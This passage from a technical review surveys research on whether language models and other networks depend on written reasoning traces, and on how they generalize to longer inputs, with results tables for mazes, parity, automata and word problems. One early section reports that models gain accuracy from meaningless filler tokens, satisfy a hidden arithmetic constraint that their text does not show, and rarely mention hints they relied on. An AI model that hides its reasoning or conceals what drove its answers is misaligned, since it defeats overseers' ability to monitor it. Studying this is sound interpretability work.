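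Some designs remove the other routes to the answer. *CASE* (2026) describes an ideal in which the answer depends only on the written reasoning, but notes that this is difficult in natural language. One likely reason is that people rarely restate every relevant fact from the question in their working. It is easy for parity, because the answer needs only the last state. The inductive scratchpad from *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* hides all the old states except the last, but this removes only some of the routes, because the model could still compute a state from the question alone. The remaining routes can be removed by giving the model only the last state and the next input, and using ordinary code to read off the answer. This works only if the trace records the full state.

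### Do answers depend on the written reasoning?

In language models, answers depend on the trace to some extent. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the model had written for another problem. On average, this lowered the probability of the original answer in every model tested. The result shows that more than the trace's length matters, but not that the model uses each step. Reasoning about another problem may also mislead the model.

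Models can also do useful computation that their text doesn't show. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 frontier models meaningless filler tokens on three synthetic tasks. Many improved, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main task. Training Qwen3-235B with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning did not produce a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

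Other studies find that how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and observes that models sometimes bypass what they have written. It also cites a finding that reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

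### Mazes solved with traces from other mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) challenge the value of correct traces more directly in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Each trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, repeatedly removes the one with the lowest estimated total path length, and adds its neighbors to the list. The trace records each cell the algorithm adds or removes, so a program can check it exactly.

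The corrupted version kept the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths but shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each model learned to write a trace for an unrelated maze before giving the path. The experiment used two training sets, one of mazes without loops, made with Wilson's algorithm, and one of cave-like mazes with loops, made with the method from an earlier project, Searchformer.

| Test mazes | Wilson training, paths only | Wilson training, correct traces | Wilson training, swapped traces | Cave training, correct traces | Cave training, swapped traces |
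|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk (loops) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer (loops) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

None of the swapped models' traces was valid. The advantage of swapped traces on the cave mazes also appeared with a different random initialization and with a different shuffle.

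These results show that a gain from training on traces doesn't have to come from learning the right steps. A swapped trace may show what a search looks like in general, but it contains no information about the maze it accompanies, so it can't have taught the Wilson model which search steps each maze required. Yet the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 83%. The trace may have let the model do more computation, or made training easier in some other way.

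These maze results are weaker evidence against the identification argument, because the models trained on correct traces hadn't matched the steps exactly, as the argument requires. In tests across all five kinds of maze, the first error in the trace was malformed text in 36% of the Wilson model's responses, against 10% for the swapped version. The swapped models may have done better partly because they could finish their traces more reliably. The traces also don't repeat the list of open cells at each step, so the model has to reconstruct it from a trace that keeps getting longer.

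The comparison also did not test longer chains. The unfamiliar mazes differed in structure, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested length separately, only with correct traces. In that test, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens had not learned A* well enough to run it for longer. It solved 67.8% of new problems with traces in that range, 35.0% of those with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

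As swapped traces replaced correct ones in the training data, accuracy first fell, then recovered when nearly all the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths didn't reliably improve the traces. On cave mazes, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

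The advantage of swapped traces disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model. Correct traces gave the best results on four of the five kinds of maze, including 99.3% on depth-first mazes, against 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with paths only. Swapped traces did worse than paths only on four of the five. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their main experiments, but the results fit better with the idea that correct steps help a model that can learn them.

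### Mismatched traces on longer problems

A similar experiment on arithmetic did include problems longer than those in training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on synthetic word problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that needed up to 23. They compared correct traces with traces from other problems, and with traces in which they had shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences.

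| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the models trained on swapped traces learned almost nothing useful for the longer problems. They also did worse than models trained without traces, which did not happen in the mazes. Their decent average in training came mostly from short problems, which they could solve without a relevant trace. The models trained on lightly scrambled traces never wrote a trace that passed the checker, but most of the sentences they trained on were intact and showed correct steps.

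Correct traces helped greatly on longer problems but didn't guarantee success. The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. More than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct syntax and arithmetic but didn't follow the relationships in the problem. A step can use the wrong quantity and still give the right result, for instance if the right and wrong quantities both equal 21.

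The correct traces also left the rule for choosing steps ambiguous. Every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so "compute what the question needs" and "compute toward the end of the chain" produced the same traces. To separate the two rules, Puduppully and colleagues kept the problem text but asked for a different quantity. In problems with 20 operations and many irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led toward the original end of the chain.

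## Trained networks on longer inputs, with and without traces

With correct traces, the word-problem models generalized somewhat beyond 15 operations, but their accuracy fell as the problems grew. The cause is easier to isolate with bit strings and small automata, because the trace can record the full state and the training data can include every kind of step. If a network trained this way still fails on longer inputs, the cause must be something other than missing state or unfamiliar steps.

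### Scratchpads and longer bit strings

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on two tasks. For parity, the training strings had 10 to 21 bits and the test strings had up to 40. For variable assignment, the model had to give the final value of a true-or-false variable in a short program, with 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing. Models trained only on answers were nearly perfect within the training range and got rapidly worse beyond it. Model size, which ranged from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, made little difference.

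These models seem to have learned parity by counting. In a separate experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied, from 10 to 20 in training. The model was perfect in that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that it counted the ones and chose its answer based on the total, in which case training would not have taught it the answer for a total of 21.

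Training on scratchpads led to similar failures, even though the scratchpad listed the running parity after every bit and the strings contained all four transitions many times. The position codes might not have worked at distances longer than any in training, or the models might have been stopping too early. Anil and colleagues therefore padded the examples so that all had the same number of tokens and the bit needed for each step was always the same distance away. This helped, but large errors remained.

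The errors also began early in the chain. On strings longer than any in training, the model failed at steps that it performed correctly at the same positions in shorter strings. The additional bits must have changed how it processed the earlier ones, so it had not learned a rule that depends only on one state and one bit. Anil and colleagues conclude that distraction by such additional bits was the main cause of failure.

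The training data also did not determine which solution a model learned. Some models trained on parity answers had the same architecture, data and in-range loss but very different accuracy on longer strings, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. A LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could track up to 20 flips quite accurately when its prompt included a few short worked examples of a coin-flip version of parity. After fine-tuning on prompts with such examples, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the chain, whereas models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt had abruptly higher error rates per step on longer strings. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt didn't help with variable assignment, which the model did poorly before any fine-tuning, so the model may have learned a rule for parity in pretraining that fine-tuning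 could only preserve. The format of the coin-flip trace may also have helped, because each line repeats a number and a name from the matching line of the problem, which marks the current place much as Xiao and Liu's tags do.

### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer can get every state of an automaton right without working step by step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length *T*, that reproduces the automaton's states exactly and whose number of layers grows more slowly than *T*.

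The basic method is to combine transitions before applying them to a state. In the parity machine, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "keep". For 1010, one layer can combine the first two bits into one "switch" and the last two into another, and a second layer can combine these into "keep". A string of 1,000 bits needs about 10 layers. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows like log *T*, where *T* is the input length.

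Many automata need only a constant number of layers. Parity needs one, because attention can average the bits and the feedforward part can then determine whether the total is odd or even. A constant number of layers is not enough for automata that can produce every permutation of five items, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

The one-layer shortcut for parity has a built-in length limit because its feedforward part must give the right answer for every total up to *T*. Strings of at most *T* bits have no totals above *T*, so they provide no examples of what the layer should output for larger totals.

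In experiments on many automata, ordinary training produced shortcuts that generalized poorly to unseen lengths. The networks had to output the state after every input, so the training data amounted to a full trace. But they produced all the states in one pass, without taking any earlier output state as input. Training them to match the trace therefore didn't make them compute each state from the previous one.

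Liu and colleagues got step-by-step solutions by training transformers to write the states one at a time, so the network could read them, and by biasing it toward recent tokens. The inductive scratchpad in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* takes this approach further.

### Hints in algorithm learning

Researchers who train networks to imitate classic algorithms call the intermediate steps "hints". *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) collects textbook algorithms for sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry so that different groups can test their methods on the same problems.

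In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained networks only on inputs and outputs and got results competitive with training on hints. They set new records on several problems, with a large improvement on sorting. But they also improved the architecture and added an objective that regularizes the intermediate computation without showing the algorithm's steps, so the result doesn't establish that hints are harmful in themselves.

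One plausible explanation is that hints tie the network to a method that doesn't suit it. Insertion sort moves one item at a time, whereas a network that compares all pairs at once could place each item by counting how many others are smaller. Both methods sort correctly, but only the first can match an insertion-sort trace. The induction argument requires the class to contain the steps as well as the answers, but in practice the steps must also be easy for the network to learn.

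### Complete and incomplete traces

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, varied how much of each trace they included in the training data. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on two tasks. One was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. The other was to count the ways to cross a row of cells in steps of one, two or three while avoiding forbidden cells. They also fine-tuned the language model Phi-3.5-mini on a third task, which was to recover linear equations from data and use them to compute new values.

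| Task | Change from training to test | Answers, in range | Answers, new problems | Full traces, in range | Full traces, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | lengths 20 and 40, then 30 | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | lengths 4 and 16, then 10 | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, first setting | numbers of variables and equations | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
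| Equations, second setting | numbers of variables and equations | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

Wang and colleagues summarize the answer-trained models' scores as about 80% in range and 10% outside it, but the four in-range figures above average 67%. They graded the trace models more strictly, requiring correct intermediate results as well as a correct answer.

In the first two tasks, the test length lies *between* the training lengths, so the gap does not measure extrapolation. A trace for 16 numbers contains steps at every position that a list of 10 needs. Training on answers alone provides examples at two separate lengths, with no such steps to help with a third. Even with 10 million examples, the answer-trained models solved only about 30% of the new problems.

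Wang and colleagues made traces coarser by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. Models trained on 70% or all of the steps did better on new problems than models trained only on answers, but keeping 30% or 50% of the steps reduced accuracy on new problems. In preliminary runs, removing a fixed portion of each trace also reduced this accuracy.

Leaving random gaps in a trace probably does more damage than shortening it the way Altabaa and colleagues shortened their automaton traces, which kept neighboring states together. With random gaps, the next entry may be one step ahead or four, so no single step function produces the whole trace. The full traces were also unusually explicit, since each step repeated the current input and the earlier states it depended on.

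### What networks share across lengths

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compared architectures and trace formats across more than 200,000 training runs. The main task was to add numbers modulo *m*, which is parity when *m* is 2. Some networks were trained on only the final sum. Others had to write the running sums after reading the whole input. A third group used an aligned trace, outputting each running sum as they read the corresponding number.

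The transformer had six layers. One recurrent network was an LSTM, which uses gates to control what its state keeps, and another was a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a matrix determined by the current input. The table gives results for parity with mixed training lengths of up to 20 bits. The third column gives the size of the smallest training set on which at least one of 15 runs learned the task within the training range. The last column gives results for networks trained on all the available data.

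| Network | Supervision | Training strings needed | Accuracy at 40 bits (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | answers | not learned | 0.00 |
| Transformer | trace after the input | 744 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | aligned trace | about 2,000 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | answers | 64 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | trace after the input | about 13,400 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | aligned trace | 2 | 1.00 |
| Dense state-space model | answers | 38 | 1.00 |
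| Dense state-space model | trace after the input | not learned | 0.00 |
| Dense state-space model | aligned trace | 2 | 1.00 |

The transformer learned the task only when trained with the trace, and even then it was not accurate on inputs twice as long as those in training. The recurrent networks extrapolated when trained on answers alone, because each update can use only the current state and the next bit. They did badly when the trace came after the input, because they had to remember the whole string before writing the first sum.

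Recurrent networks still needed traces for harder tasks. On sums modulo 20 with the same mix of lengths, the LSTM never learned the task from answers alone, but 870 aligned traces were enough for it to learn. LSTMs trained on aligned traces also had perfect accuracy on inputs twice the training length.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how much training on one input length helps a network learn others. They divided the total data that separate models need to learn one length each by the data that one model needs to learn all the lengths together, so a ratio above 1 means that it helps. For transformers with traces written after the input, the ratio was 0.28 on sums modulo 5. Such a transformer needed 30 examples to learn sums of exactly ten numbers, but about 1,100 to learn every length from two to ten. Recurrent networks had ratios well above 1 with answers or aligned traces, the conditions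 in which they extrapolated.

These numbers are consistent with the theory that the number of traces needn't grow with the length of the chain. At fixed lengths, the transformer needed 33 examples for sums of 5 numbers and 34 for sums of 30. But the theory covers each length separately, and the transformer learned each length almost as a separate task.

Not all transformers fail this way. Xiao and Liu's transformer, which worked from small windows of a two-row trace, extrapolated well on parity. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not restrict their transformers' attention or mark the current position.

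### Repeating a step without showing it

If a network's main weakness is that it doesn't reuse the same step, another remedy is to build the reuse into the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* trains a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, using final answers alone. The block runs *n* times for parity of *n* bits and *n* + 1 times for addition of *n*-digit numbers.

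Training on varied lengths then gives indirect evidence about the steps. Suppose the block already solves four-bit problems in four rounds. If its first round on a five-bit problem leaves the equivalent of a four-bit problem, the other four rounds can solve it, so the block has only one new round to learn. The training objective doesn't require the first round to do this, but this solution requires little new learning because the block uses the same weights at every length.

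Setting the number of rounds requires knowing how many steps the problem takes, though not what the steps are. Ordinary answer-only training doesn't provide that number. At test time, the model can run for the correct number of rounds or stop at the round where it is most confident.

*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) instead attributes the advantage of looping to flatter minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error. On a synthetic language, looped attention was more accurate than a single pass on sequences longer than those in training, in tests of up to 17 symbols. Flatness and reuse of the step could both contribute, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

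The network in Pert, Alrajeh and Russo's *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) merges neighboring symbols into summaries, then merges neighboring summaries until only one is left. It uses the same weights in every round, and a 500-symbol string takes nine rounds. This resembles the pairwise shortcut of Liu and colleagues, except that the number of rounds grows with the string's length. The network is biased toward merging rules that give the same result however the symbols are grouped, so that its output matches what a left-to-right machine would compute.

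They trained on final answers for strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. These are four of their 21 tasks:

| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer with randomized positions | Merging network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 49.9% | 100% |
| Position on a ring after a series of moves | 100% | 60.3% | 23.3% | 100% |
| Modular arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 31.4% | 100% |
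| Brackets nested at most 12 deep | 92.7% | 82.1% | 98.7% | 96.0% |

The merging network was perfect on 18 tasks, and the other three all involved nested brackets. A machine for brackets up to 12 deep needs 14 states, one for each depth from 0 to 12 and one for failure. The bound of Chen, Ma and Li implies that the answers for all strings up to length 26 would identify it. But the network was trained on only a sample of strings, and short random strings rarely contain some of the combinations needed to process long ones. Accuracy rose to at least 99.9% with training strings of up to 100 symbols. On nested list operations, which go beyond finite-state machines, every network in the comparison lost accuracy on inputs longer than those in its training.

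### More repetition than the training data require

Repetition can even determine a function that the training data do not fully specify. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a rule that moves each state one place around a cycle. With three states, for example, the true rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. If the training data show only the first two moves and the class contains every function on three states, 2 could go to any of the three.

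Now suppose the learner has to pick a function *f* and apply it twice. For two applications to take 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, *f* must send 0 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. Applying *f* twice to 2 then gives 0, which is correct. The data are the same as before, but only one function in the smaller class fits them.

The number of repetitions has to suit the task. For example, no function applied three times produces a three-state cycle, because three moves around such a cycle return every state to its start. For a cycle of 2,311 states, Xue and colleagues show that only the true rule fits for at least three quarters of all sufficiently large numbers of repetitions.

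Repetition can also help when the class still contains wrong functions. In another of their examples, the true function doubles one of its inputs. The model is the sum of a part that multiplies by at most 1.1 in each repetition and a part that memorizes the training data. With one repetition, the multiplying part can't reach 2, so memorization makes up the difference. With eight, it can reach about 2.14, and a penalty on large weights favors it over memorization. The squared error is at most 0.006 within the training range. On new inputs, it is at least 0.81 with one repetition but at most 0.056 with eight or more.

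Experiments showed a similar delay. Looped transformers trained to make four jumps through a sequence were almost perfect on problems within the training range with about two rounds, but their accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising until about 44 rounds. Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on polynomial equations, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on new equations stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens per response, but accuracy on arithmetic expressions, a different topic, kept improving as the limit rose to 4,096. With the two smallest limits, the model received almost no reward until its responses suddenly got shorter and it began learning to answer with little working.

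The held-out sequences also required four jumps and differed only in whether the visited positions added up to an odd number, so they do not test longer inputs. The results show that solutions with good accuracy in range can still differ, but more rounds may not help with longer inputs. Xue and colleagues also point out that some shortcuts could survive both repetition and the penalty.

### What looped transformers do on longer chains

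Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internal workings of two looped transformers trained on answers alone. In the main task, the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "employer" or "birthplace", and must follow them in order. Training problems had at most 11 relations. One model ran for a number of rounds matched to the input length, while the other trained with random numbers of rounds.

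The matched model had learned a step-by-step method, although it was trained without traces. It kept the current entity at the answer position, and in each round its attention moved to the next relation. On problems with 14 relations, the researchers could read the correct intermediate entity, the one a trace would have listed, at that position in every round.

The network had also learned to mark which relations it had already used by changing their internal representations. When Liang and colleagues gave the 14th relation the representation of an already used one, the share of correct steps there fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between the representations of unused and used relations, measured at earlier positions, restored it to 93.8%. This difference serves the same purpose as Xiao and Liu's tags, but the network learned it on its own.

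The same model failed on much longer inputs. With 30 tokens, only 5.5% of the steps at relations 12 to 19 were correct. Liang and colleagues then replaced the stored entity with its counterpart from a 20-token version of the same problem, which raised the figure to 83.6%. The step therefore still mostly worked, but the longer input had damaged the state it acts on. The strength of the marks for unused relations also fell, from about 28 at position 15 to 9.1 at position 23.

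The model with random numbers of rounds instead passed the entity along the list, from one relation's position to the next. After extra rounds, the researchers could still identify the entity there 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. The information was still present, but no longer in a form that the next step could use.

Models sometimes answered longer chains correctly without the expected states. In another task, each step multiplies the state by a given number and adds 1, modulo *M*. When *M* is 50, multiplying by 10 gives the same result for any two states that differ by 5, so the model doesn't need to distinguish between them. When *M* is prime, multiplying by any number between 1 and *M* − 1 keeps all states distinct. Both models extrapolated more often when *M* wasn't prime, and earlier states were often hard to find in those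 successful runs. The matched model extrapolated for every composite *M* tested, but 11 was the only prime for which it did.

### Hidden steps in a language model

Repetition without traces did worse in Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, where hidden steps trained only on answers gave no gain on grade-school word problems. The training signal reached mainly the first of the six hidden steps, and the hidden states drifted away from the region that written steps occupy. Both problems make it hard for the model to learn what each step should do.

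Their successful method replaced written steps with hidden ones in stages, so that each hidden step had to help predict the remaining written steps. Accuracy reached 31.2% when they reset the optimizer at each stage, and 24.7% when they did not. Training a decoder to reconstruct the text of each step from the hidden state raised the best result to 39.1%, close to the 43.1% for written traces. Without the staged training, the decoder left accuracy at 18.2%. It provides a training signal for what each step should contain, but does little to help the model use that content to reach the next step.

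The looped experiments had easier conditions because their shortest problems needed only a few rounds, which gave the block a clear signal, and the longer ones reused the same rule, while word problems may need a different operation at each step. Chen and colleagues' main results also concern problems like those in training, so answer-only training failed even without longer problems.

### Sorting the results by premise

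In this table, "reachable" means that training found a suitable step function.

| Premise | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | full traces of Wang and colleagues, with test lengths between the training lengths | deeply nested brackets in the experiments of Pert and colleagues, until training strings became longer |
| Time-invariance | recurrent networks, looped transformers and the merging network, by design | scratchpads of Anil and colleagues; transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues; shortcuts of Liu and colleagues |
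| Full state | running sums and parities | random gaps in the traces of Wang and colleagues |
| Reachable | transformers with full traces, in range; recurrent networks on parity | transformers on 20-bit parity answers; hidden steps of Chen and colleagues trained on answers |

The looped models of Liang and colleagues don't fit into any single row. They learned a reusable step but failed later because the state decayed, which violates the premise of exact matching.

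Transformers trained with traces usually failed to be time-invariant, a property the trace doesn't enforce. Looped and recurrent networks are time-invariant by design, but they may still not learn the step when trained on answers. The LSTM trained on sums modulo 20 had both an aligned trace, which made the step learnable, and an architecture that applied the step the same way at every position.
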